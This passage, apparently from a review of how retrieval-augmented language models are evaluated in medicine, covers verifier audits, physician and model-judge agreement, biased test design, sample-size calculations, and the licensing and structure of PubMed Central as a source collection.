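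The automatic judge nearly eliminated the 13-point difference in support rate. That judge was a version of Llama 3.3, the model behind the larger entry, which may have made it lenient. It is also far from perfect when it has no such link to the text it is judging. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) compared its labels with experts' labels on whether an abstract supports a sentence, and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 77 out of 100.

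To measure completeness, BioGen uses a program to sort the relevant sentences from all the entries into ten groups, however simple the question. An answer's score is the share of these groups it touches on, rather than the share of a fixed list of facts. The smaller Llama scored 43.0% and the larger one 34.7%, and Bakker and Kamps note that the smaller model wrote the longest responses.

Good answers do not always have good citations. In one BioGen entry, experts accepted 93.3% of the answers, but only 22.6% of the citations supported the sentences that cited them.

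A more basic check is whether the cited work exists at all:

invented-reference rate = references that cannot be found / references checked

Kim and colleagues first matched each reference to the retrieved passages. For a subset of questions, they then searched by hand for the title, authors and source of each unmatched reference. *VerifAI* (2026), which presents a biomedical search engine, counts invented PubMed identifiers, which a program can check. Passing either check doesn't show that a reference supports the claim, since a real paper can be unrelated to it. PubMed also numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up identifier may belong to a real article.

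### An audit of an automatic checker

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so many developers use a verifier, a model that checks each claim against retrieved passages. The verifier's mistakes then become part of the error rate. Masimov and colleagues measured how much they contribute, using four European Society of Cardiology guidelines.

The researchers wrote 160 questions, 100 about patients taken from published case reports and 60 about specific facts such as thresholds. A practising internist reviewed every question. The document store held 627 records from the guidelines, and the researchers had checked its tables and figures against the originals by hand.

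The pipeline works in a different order from the one described so far, because it generates first and retrieves only to check:

1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims.
3. For each claim about a guideline, the system retrieves five passages.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
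5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, for up to three rounds.

The audit therefore shows how well retrieved text can be used to catch errors, but not whether a model makes fewer errors when it is given the passages before it writes.

The researchers ran all 160 questions through four retrieval configurations, three times each, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claims, counting repeats across runs and configurations. The researchers then went through all 606 by hand, and the internist confirmed the ones they considered true hallucinations:

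- 284 were true hallucinations, which contradicted the guideline;
- 235 were verifier errors, where the claim agreed with the guideline;
- 50 were deviations between sources, where another source backed the claim and the guideline did not directly contradict it;
- 37 were version mismatches, where the claim followed another edition.

The verifier's precision, the share of refuted claims that were true hallucinations, was 284/606, or 47%. An evaluation that trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as it had really found. The configurations differed only modestly:

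| Retrieval configuration | Claims refuted | True hallucinations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Records split into small pieces | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small pieces, from the right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small pieces, from the right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

The last configuration had an advantage that a real system might lack, since the researchers knew which section each question came from.

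Recall was worse than precision. The 284 flags came from 59 distinct hallucinations, of which a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures are probably too high, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged.

As a further test, the researchers had GPT-5.4 repeat the verifier's work on all 606 refuted claims and on 300 accepted ones. The two models gave the same verdict in 74.2% of cases. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

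κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each model rejected claims, chance alone would produce about 47.9% agreement, so κ = (0.742 − 0.479)/(1 − 0.479) = 0.505, conventionally called "moderate". Agreement between models also does not prove they are right. GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted.

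To find out what the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and judged five of them wrong. One gave a threshold for the atrial heart rate as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample deliberately included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, three of which were wrong, against two of the other 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 accepted claims gives the miss rate:

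(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%. A 3.2% error rate among the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted implies about 450 wrong ones, more than the 284 it caught.

The correction step properly corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. It also rewrote correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, and 15 of these 75 distinct claims became false. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted, of which 49 were real errors. Correction had introduced 17 of those errors (35%).

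Masimov and colleagues report a final error rate of 1.7%, or 32 of 1,920 final answers. This is the share of answers, not claims, with a real error that the verifier was still flagging at the end. It leaves out wrong claims that the verifier had accepted. If there were about 450 of those and most survived into the final answers, there would be roughly one for every four answers. One internist made all the clinical judgements, so nobody knows how often a second doctor would have disagreed.

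### Correcting an error rate

Precision and the miss rate together turn a verifier's count into an estimate of the real error rate. If f is the share of claims flagged, p the verifier's precision and m the miss rate among accepted claims, then

estimated error rate = f × p + (1 − f) × m

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier flags 100 of 1,000 claims, for an apparent error rate of 10%. In the audit, 47% of flagged claims (the precision) and 3.2% of accepted claims (the miss rate) were false. At those rates, about 47 of the 100 flagged claims and 29 of the 900 accepted claims are false, for a total of 76 and an error rate of 7.6%. If claims that follow another edition also count as errors, the precision rises to 53% and the estimated error rate to 8.2%.

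The correction matters most when comparing two systems. Suppose a developer adds a collection of guidelines, and the verifier searches the same store as the model that writes the answers. Better passages may lead the verifier to reject fewer correct claims, even if the answers are no better. Or the answers may improve while the unfamiliar text makes the verifier less accurate. In the table, the counts of flagged claims and the precisions in the last two rows are invented, and the miss rate is 3.2% throughout.

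| System | Flagged per 1,000 claims | Verifier's precision | Apparent error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 100 | 47% | 10% | 7.6% |
| After: fewer false alarms, same answers | 60 | 80% | 6% | 7.8% |
| After: better answers, more false alarms | 100 | 25% | 10% | 5.4% |

In the second row, the apparent error rate falls by 40%, although the answers contain as many false claims as before. In the third, the apparent rate stays the same even though the answers have improved by about two percentage points. A developer who reused the precision measured on the old system would get both comparisons wrong, so each system needs its own hand-checked sample.

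That sample should include accepted claims as well as flagged ones. Checking 100 flagged claims by hand gives a precision near 50% to within about ten points, and that uncertainty changes the estimated error rate in the first row by only one point. The audit's miss rate also came from 100 hand-checked claims, but it applies to the 900 claims that the verifier accepted, so its interval puts the same estimate anywhere between 5.3% and 10.7%.

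## How raters and test design shape the result

A second internist might have given the guideline audit different results, because doctors often disagree about whether a medical answer is good enough.

### Why medical answers are hard to judge

Some of the best data on rater disagreement come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 48,562 criteria for grading answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a single criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

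Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant information or used unclear wording, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was ambiguous and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in medicine itself therefore does not seem to be the main reason for disagreement, and test writers could avoid some of it by stating details such as the patient's age or current drugs. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it may be inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at borderline breast biopsies a second time and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

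Conflicting guidance, such as the four daily limits for paracetamol, also makes judging harder, as do questions with several acceptable answers. For example, one good answer about poison ivy might recommend calamine lotion and another hydrocortisone cream. A rater who compares both with a single reference answer may mark one of them down.

Omissions are harder to see than errors. A reader can catch a wrong dose by checking a source. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer that describes a drug's benefits correctly and leaves out a dangerous interaction gives the patient no sign that anything is missing.

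### What agreement between raters implies

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians label short answers from five models as correct or incorrect. All ten rated answers to the same 200 questions, which came from flashcards for the German medical exam. On average, two physicians gave the same label 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.612, on the border between what researchers usually call "moderate" and "substantial" agreement.

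Kappa's correction for chance matters most when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad. Only 13.6% of the answers from the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, were correct. Two doctors who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 76.5% of the time (0.136² + 0.864²). Hallucination studies usually have a similar imbalance because most claims are not hallucinated, so a high percentage of agreement on its own is weak evidence that the raters are reliable.

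A rough model shows what this level of agreement means for a comparison of two systems. Suppose each answer has a right label, and each doctor independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two doctors then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and 84.1% agreement implies that e is about 8.7%. If a single doctor grades each answer, then

measured rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

A system that hallucinates in 10% of its answers would have a measured rate of 17.0%, and one that hallucinates in 5% would have a measured rate of 12.8%. Halving the true rate would therefore lower the measured rate by only a quarter. Real raters also make some of the same mistakes as each other, and these don't show up in agreement figures.

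Raters also differ in strictness. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, this explains only 2.4% of the variation in labels, but that is enough for the pass rates of two randomly chosen physicians to differ by about seven percentage points on the same material. If one physician grades the answers written with retrieval and another grades the rest, the difference in strictness could easily exceed the effect of retrieval, which is often only a point or two. The same people should therefore grade both sets, without knowing which system wrote which answer.

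### What published studies check

Few studies give readers enough information to judge the raters. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review from Capital Medical University in Beijing, covers 157 health-care studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

| What the studies did | Number of studies |
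|---|---|
| Tested the system only offline, outside any clinical workflow | 140 of 157 (89%) |
| Evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Tested how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
| Measured safety formally | 45 of 157 (29%) |
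| Used human raters | 94 of 157 (60%) |
| Reported how far those raters agreed | 26 of 94 (28%) |
| Used a model as a judge | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Reported a control for the judge's biases | 15 of 41 (37%) |

The reviewers counted only what studies reported, so a team that measured agreement but did not publish it counts as not having measured it. They also did not grade the studies' quality, so the counts show how often studies reported each check but not how well the teams carried it out.

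All 157 systems searched for documents, but 110 of the studies did not assess what the search returned, which makes the published gains hard to explain. If a system in one of those 110 studies does better than its baseline, the cause may be the retrieved passages, a new prompt or a different answer format. A disappointing result is just as hard to interpret, since the developer may have cut the documents into pieces of the wrong size.

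Studies also measure "safety" in very different ways. Of the 45 studies that measured it, 22 mainly used safety or harm ratings within a broader scoring scheme. Ten looked at specific clinical outcomes, such as whether the system caught a contraindication or underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. A two-point gain on a general safety scale would be weak evidence that patients are less likely to receive a drug that could harm them.

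### Models as judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so many teams use a language model to grade the answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 health-care studies that used model judges. In 42 of them the judge scored each answer by itself, and in the other seven it chose the better of two answers.

The prompt can leave much or little to the judge. DeLucia and colleagues tried three ways of asking whether an answer was complete:

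- a three-point scale, on which the judge decides whether anything of great or little clinical significance is missing;
- a five-point scale based on how much harm the omissions could cause;
- a checklist of facts for that particular question, scored by the share that the answer includes.

Philipp and colleagues told each judge to act as an expert medical evaluator and gave it the physicians' definitions of "correct" and "incorrect". The judge saw five answers at once but had to assess each one separately, and it could reply only with fixed labels.

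#### Self-preference and length

A judge may favour answers that it wrote itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice, and then ranked all eight answers to each question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

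self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model ranks its answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, self-preference is 2. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so writing good answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

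Hiding the models' names did not remove the effect. On a subset of 200 questions, it was slightly larger with names hidden (1.24 places) than with names shown (1.15). Dropping the scoring criteria also changed it little, to 1.26 places on 100 questions. The judges may favor a familiar style or certain kinds of evidence. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their rankings cannot show which judges agreed most closely with physicians.

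Answer length can also distort rankings. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after accounting for the model that wrote it. Part of this gain may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more of the necessary facts.

In tests of retrieval, length bias may be a more serious problem than self-preference. These tests usually compare a model's answers with and without retrieved passages, so self-preference should largely cancel out. But passages can change how long an answer is and how many sources it names, and a judge may reward those changes even if the medical content is no better. Reporting the length of both sets of answers would help readers notice this.

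Judges can also make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Li and colleagues found that 36 of the 49 studies used GPT-family judges, and 27 used no other family. If a GPT model makes a false claim about a drug, a GPT judge may accept it because it makes the same error. Only physicians or a reliable source would reveal the error, but 13 of the studies involved no human experts, and the 36 that did had a median of three.

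#### How judges compare with physicians

How closely model judges agree with physicians depends on the task. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine and got an average kappa of 0.709. Against the majority of all ten physicians, the best of nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 and the weakest reached 0.327. Combining five models by vote gave almost the same result as the best one alone. On open questions from Polish medical exams, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

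A strong judge therefore seems able to grade short exam answers about as consistently as an individual doctor. In the German study, however, four of the five models that graded their own answers showed self-preference, accepting them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than unrelated judges did.

The model judges also rarely abstained. Physicians were told to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and their median abstention rate was 2.7% on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Developers cannot rely on such judges to identify difficult cases to send to a doctor.

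Judges do much worse at detecting omissions. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would save them almost no work.

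Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons in only 24.6% of cases. Their verdicts on one answer about exercise in pregnancy would count as agreement if only the verdicts were compared. But the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

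Part of the reference standard came from a model, which weakens the evidence. GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria to the HealthBench answers. In the other dataset, clinicians marked the omissions themselves, and the best judge scored only 0.56. The judges tested were GPT-5 Mini and two older open-weight models, so current models may do better, but that would need to be tested.

*AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that a judge should be checked against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that recognises correct answers may still fail to notice that a warning is missing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that judges sometimes invent flaws or misdescribe the answer they are grading, so developers should read a sample of the judge's explanations as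 well as its scores.

### What physician-written rubrics add

HealthBench is designed to make the judge's job easier. Physicians write a rubric of specific criteria, and a model judges whether the answer meets each one. The judge can therefore notice an omission without having to think of the missing fact. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for harmful content. The rubric resembles the must-have statements used to score completeness, with penalties added.

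How well a judge performs probably depends on who writes its checklist. When DeLucia and colleagues had models write checklists for questions that lacked physicians' criteria, the judges' AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance. They could not fairly test the physician-written checklists, because a model had used them to create the reference labels.

OpenAI's own check is more encouraging. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria with an F1 score of 0.709 against physicians' labels, averaged over "met" and "not met". Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The model was therefore about as reliable as a physician, but physicians were not very reliable on this task. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score.

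OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, built from real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write and finalize the rubric for each example, and OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

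In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians, rather than a model, judged the responses. Across 3,500 responses, they rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above answers written by other physicians. Using physicians avoids a model's bias towards its own answers, though physicians may also favour a fluent style. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. Automatic monitors flagged those issues, so the real drop may be larger or smaller, depending on how often the monitors are wrong.

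These results suggest that current models write good medical answers, but they are not evidence that a specialised collection improves those answers. To test that, someone would have to run the same model on the same conversations with and without the collection, and have graders apply the rubrics to both sets of answers.

### Tests that favour the added collection

Good raters cannot correct for questions that favour the collection. Researchers most often introduce this bias by writing questions from documents that are also in the collection. PubMedQA, a widely used set of research questions, comes from PubMed abstracts. Such questions probably also share the abstracts' vocabulary, which makes the right document easier to find.

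This can exaggerate the benefit for patients several times over. GPT-3.5 gained 33 points from PubMed on questions of this kind. If only a third of patients' questions had a matching document, and retrieval made no difference to the rest, the gain for patients would be 11 points. Retrieval could also make answers to the rest worse, which would reduce the gain further.

Researchers can avoid this by gathering questions independently of the document collection. They can also remove each question's source document before running the test, which shows whether the rest of the collection is useful.

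#### A Swedish example

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) reports one of the larger gains from retrieval. On questions from the Swedish exam for doctors, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.15% without retrieval and 65.57% with it. Moëll and colleagues urge caution because they built the benchmark and could add context tailored to its questions. In their view, the experiment shows that developers can add context that answers specific questions, but not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe.

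The baseline is also imperfect, because it does not seem to cover the same questions as the retrieval test. Moëll and colleagues tested retrieval on 488 questions, and the score of 65.57% corresponds to 320 correct answers. The baseline score of 52.15% corresponds to 279 correct answers out of 535, the full exam set. On the full set, the system with retrieval would have scored 59.8% if it had answered the remaining 47 questions wrongly and 68.6% if it had answered them all correctly, a gain of between 7.7 and 16.4 points.

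Formatting may explain some of Gemini's improvement with retrieval. The benchmark marks a correct choice as wrong if the model leaves out the option label, such as "a)", or adds an explanation. Gemini's score without retrieval was far below the 86% of GPT-4.1, another general model, and some of Gemini's failures may have been formatting errors. If the retrieval prompt led Gemini to follow the required format more often, accuracy would rise even if the passages contributed nothing. Moëll and colleagues do not separate the effect of formatting from that of the passages.

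A matched baseline would use the same model version, questions and answer format, and differ only in the passages the model receives. To test the effect of the specialised collection itself, a study should add a second baseline with the same number of passages from a general collection.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Small samples make real improvements easy to miss. If journals and developers mainly publish positive results, the small studies that get published will also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because chance will often have inflated their results.

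Suppose a developer hopes that a new collection will cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 10% to 5%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With separate questions for each system, the required number of answers per system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 answers from each system. With 100 answers each, the developer would expect ten hallucinations before the change and five after it. A test of that size would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time.

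Using the same questions for both systems can reduce the number of questions needed, because the comparison then depends only on those where one system hallucinates and the other does not. If the collection fixes half the errors and introduces no new ones, about 155 questions are enough. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the developer needs roughly 440, about as many as when each system gets different questions. Retrieval both fixes and causes errors, so the real number is probably in between, and a pilot study could estimate it.

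Rater errors further increase the number of answers needed. With the 8.7% error rate from the rough model, the two systems would appear to hallucinate in 17.0% and 12.8% of answers. By the same formula, a test with separate questions would then need about 1,160 answers per system, nearly three times as many. Having several doctors grade each answer and take a majority vote would reduce the errors but multiply the cost.

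Counting claims instead of answers gives a larger sample, since 100 answers may contain 2,000 claims, but claims in the same answer are not independent because they often share a cause, such as one misleading passage. If each answer has m claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer has to multiply the number of claims required under independence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of false claims would then take about 1,250 claims, or 63 answers, from each system.

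Sample-size calculations are worth publishing because they show in advance how large an effect a study can detect. Ansari and colleagues calculated that 114 comparisons would give a 90% chance of detecting that a judge picks its own answer 65% of the time instead of 50%. That 15-point difference is much larger than researchers should expect in most retrieval studies.

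## What PubMed Central and other medical collections add to a store

A new collection can improve answers only if it holds facts that the model needs and the existing store lacks. PubMed Central is a promising source because it is very large and free to read, but developers are allowed to copy only part of it, and its articles mostly report research rather than advise patients.

### What a developer can use

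PubMed Central held 11.8 million articles in 2026 and, according to *About PMC*, has recently grown by about a million a year. PubMed is more than three times as large. *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) downloaded about 39 million PubMed records and kept about 34 million usable abstracts after cleaning. A store that combined all of both collections would therefore still lack the full text of at least two thirds of PubMed's records.

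Free to read does not mean free to copy. The rules in PubMed Central's *PMC FAQs* prohibit batch downloads from the main site and allow them only for certain datasets. The largest of these is the open-access subset. It had over six million articles in 2024, according to *BIOMEDICA* (2025), when the whole archive had about ten million. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* divides the subset into three groups by licence:

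- articles that anyone may use, including companies;
- articles for non-commercial use only;
- articles with a custom licence or none that a program can read.

A company using PubMed Central has to leave out articles licensed only for non-commercial use and check those whose licence terms are custom or unclear. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), researchers kept only articles whose licences allow commercial use. A university might keep far more, so two studies that both name PubMed Central as their source may have used quite different sets of articles.

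New research can also arrive late. Journals can usually delay an article's release for up to 12 months unless it is open access. The rule quoted in Becker Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications* ends this delay for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): manuscripts accepted since 1 July 2025 must be public on the day the journal publishes them. Developers still have to keep the store up to date. PubMed Central removed its old bulk-download files in August 2026, so update scripts that rely on them no longer find any papers.

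### Research papers and clinical advice

Under PubMed Central's *Policies*, a journal should mainly publish original research, reviews, case reports, protocols, or descriptions of datasets or procedures. Clinical guidelines are not on that list, but the archive presumably still holds many of them because most participating journals deposit complete issues. They are a small part of the collection, which also covers basic biology.

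Research papers and guidelines contain different information, so PubMed Central is likely to be more useful for finding out whether a treatment works than for deciding what to take. The ibuprofen trial by Motov and colleagues can help a doctor choose a dose, but it does not state how much a patient can safely take in a day. The full text of such a trial may list stomach ulcers among the reasons for excluding someone, but a model would have to infer the warning from that. GPT-3.5's results fit this pattern, since PubMed abstracts helped it with research questions but not with the licensing exam.

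A paper's inclusion in PubMed Central does not show that it is reliable. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Disclaimer*, the library selects publications but does not judge the quality of individual articles. The archive also includes some papers from journals the library has never reviewed, because research funders require authors to deposit them.

Some articles are added before peer review. The National Library of Medicine's *NIH Preprint Pilot* has added NIH-supported preprints from four servers since 2023. The website displays a prominent warning on each preprint, but a passage taken from the middle of one has no warning unless the developer adds it. The open-access subset also includes scanned articles dating back to the 18th century. A developer who does not filter by date could supply a model with treatment advice that doctors abandoned long ago.

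Retracted papers need care because PubMed Central does not remove them. On the website, it marks them prominently and links to the retraction notice. In the download files, the label "retraction" is on the notice, not the retracted paper, so a developer who deletes everything with that label would remove the notices and keep the retracted papers. The correct procedure is to find the paper that each notice cites, delete it from the store, and repeat the check regularly.

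### Full text against abstracts

PubMed Central mainly adds the rest of each paper to a store that already has PubMed abstracts. Researchers have studied for more than twenty years whether this helps search.

In *Textpresso*, Müller, Kenny and Sternberg (2004) searched 965 papers on the worm *C. elegans* for six types of data that an expert had already identified. Keyword searches of the abstracts found 44.6% of the relevant papers (recall), and 52.3% of the papers they returned were relevant (precision). Searching the full text raised recall to 94.7% but cut precision to 30.4%. At these rates, in a collection with 100 relevant papers, the abstract search would return about 45 of them and 41 irrelevant papers, while the full-text search would return about 95 of them and 217 irrelevant papers.

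That tradeoff suits a database curator who is willing to look through 300 results. It works less well for a system that gives a model 16 or 32 passages, because the right passage has to rank near the top.

Lin (2009), in *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?*, tested ranking directly on 162,259 genomics papers, using 36 questions based on biologists' information needs. Lin indexed the abstracts, the whole articles and the articles' paragraphs separately. With the paragraph index, Lin ranked each article by its best paragraph. The main measure was mean average precision, which averages the precision at every rank where a relevant article appears for each question, then averages the results over all questions. A question whose two relevant articles rank first and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

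| What the search engine indexed | Mean average precision, BM25 | Relevant articles in the top 20, BM25 | Mean average precision, Lucene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.163 | 32.2% | 0.129 |
| Whole articles | 0.146 | 15.8% | 0.235 |
| Paragraphs | 0.240 | 35.7% | 0.206 |

Whole articles helped under the ranking formula of Lucene, an open-source search engine, but not under BM25, while paragraphs beat abstracts under both. Lin suggests that long articles contain distractions, such as discussions of related work, that dilute the important terms. Paragraphs avoid some of this, and they give the search several chances to match an idea that the paper expresses in different words.

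The top-20 column matters more for retrieval-augmented generation. In that column, paragraphs scored only 3.5 points higher than abstracts under BM25, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came further down the list, so a system that keeps 16 passages would not benefit from it.

Abstracts may also be less likely than full papers to mix information from different contexts. Kroll, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A discovery system for narrative query graphs*, describe a search system that requires a single abstract to contain everything the user asks for. They assume that the context stays the same within an abstract, and warn against combining statements from different contexts. In a full paper, the discussion section may mention a dose from another trial with different patients, and a model could mistake it for the paper's own.

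#### A test with current models

*Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, July 2026), a more recent comparison, used two Claude models to describe what each human gene does. The first model read abstracts and extracted findings supported by a direct experiment, and the second wrote a description from those findings alone. For a test set of 100 genes, the researchers repeated the reading step with full papers.

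Full text yielded 16.2% more findings than abstracts (1,075 against 925) on the 76 genes with substantial descriptions from both versions. The reading step used about 15 times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) for full text. A model judge preferred the full-text description for 20 genes and the abstract description for 24, and called 33 a tie.

The judge's verdict is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good. Full text won 45% of the 44 comparisons that were not ties, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so either version could be modestly better. The researchers could obtain the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers, from PubMed Central and two other services. The gain in findings would probably have been larger if they had obtained all of them.

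The task was gene annotation, not clinical advice. An abstract usually states a paper's main finding about a gene, but it often leaves out the doses, side effects and exclusions that a patient's question may depend on. Full text could therefore matter more in medicine, although processing it would add to a developer's costs. A test can miss this benefit if it excludes the questions most likely to show it. Stuhlmann and colleagues, for example, dropped questions about specific facts.

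### Cutting papers into passages

Most systems save money by giving the model passages instead of whole papers, but splitting a paper can separate a fact from the text that explains it. Suppose the results section of a paper reads "The higher dose was no more effective", the methods section gives the doses as 400 and 800 mg of ibuprofen, and a table lists the side effects. A question about the effectiveness and side effects of each ibuprofen dose would require all three. If the results passage doesn't name the drug, a keyword search for ibuprofen would miss it.

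Müller and colleagues had both problems. Their system missed about 8% of the relevant sentences because the papers discussed the finding over several sentences. It also returned a sentence from a methods section that matched the search terms but contained nothing about the question.

The simplest way to split a paper into passages is to add sentences to each passage until it reaches a fixed length. *MIRIAD* (Zheng, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) did this with a limit of 1,000 tokens. A passage can then begin in the methods and end in the results. Conversion errors can also produce unusually long "sentences". The researchers checked some of these by hand and found that 67% of those with 500 to 600 tokens were irrelevant, so they dropped any sentence over 400 tokens. Some of these were presumably tables that had lost their layout, so a filter like this could also remove a table of doses.

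Structure-aware splitting follows the paper's own divisions instead. PubMed Central makes this easier by storing articles in XML, which records a document's structure. A program can cut at section boundaries, keep each table with its caption, and copy the paper's title and section heading onto every passage. In the ibuprofen example, the results passage would then have a title that names the drug, but the doses would still be in another passage. The program could also leave out the reference list or favour the results section, but Lin notes that journals do not use standard section headings.

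There is little direct evidence that structure-aware splitting improves medical answers. Lin's results support searching by paragraph, but they concern finding articles. In the cardiology audit, smaller pieces made little difference to the verifier's precision.

### Rewriting papers as questions and answers

A more radical option is to replace the passages with text that is easier to search. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three questions and answers about each passage, using only the information in it. After filtering, their dataset, MIRIAD, had 5.8 million question-answer pairs from 812,384 papers. The papers came from the research collection S2ORC, not directly from PubMed Central.

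The researchers then tested three models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Each model answered without retrieval, with raw passages, and with question-and-answer pairs from the same literature. Each kind of retrieval could add at most 1,000 tokens to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the better of two search models.

| Model | No retrieval | Raw passages | Question-and-answer pairs |
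|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8 | 74.6 | 77.2 |

The reported gain of up to 6.7% is Mixtral's relative improvement over raw passages, which is 3.8 points in absolute terms. Compared with no retrieval, the pairs added 6.2 points for Mixtral, 3.3 for Llama and only 0.4 for Claude, the strongest of the three. With the other search model, Llama gained almost nothing from the pairs and Claude lost 0.4 points.

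The experiment shows that the form of the text can matter even when the source papers stay the same, but it does not show that the question-and-answer format caused the difference. A typical pair has 75 to 100 words, so the 1,000-token limit leaves room for perhaps eight pairs, possibly from eight different papers, but only one full-length raw passage. Shorter raw passages might have closed part of the gap.

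The search model may have further disadvantaged raw passages. *Beyond Retrieval* reports that an earlier version of the model processes at most 512 tokens. If the same limit applied here, the search would have left out the second half of a 1,000-token passage.

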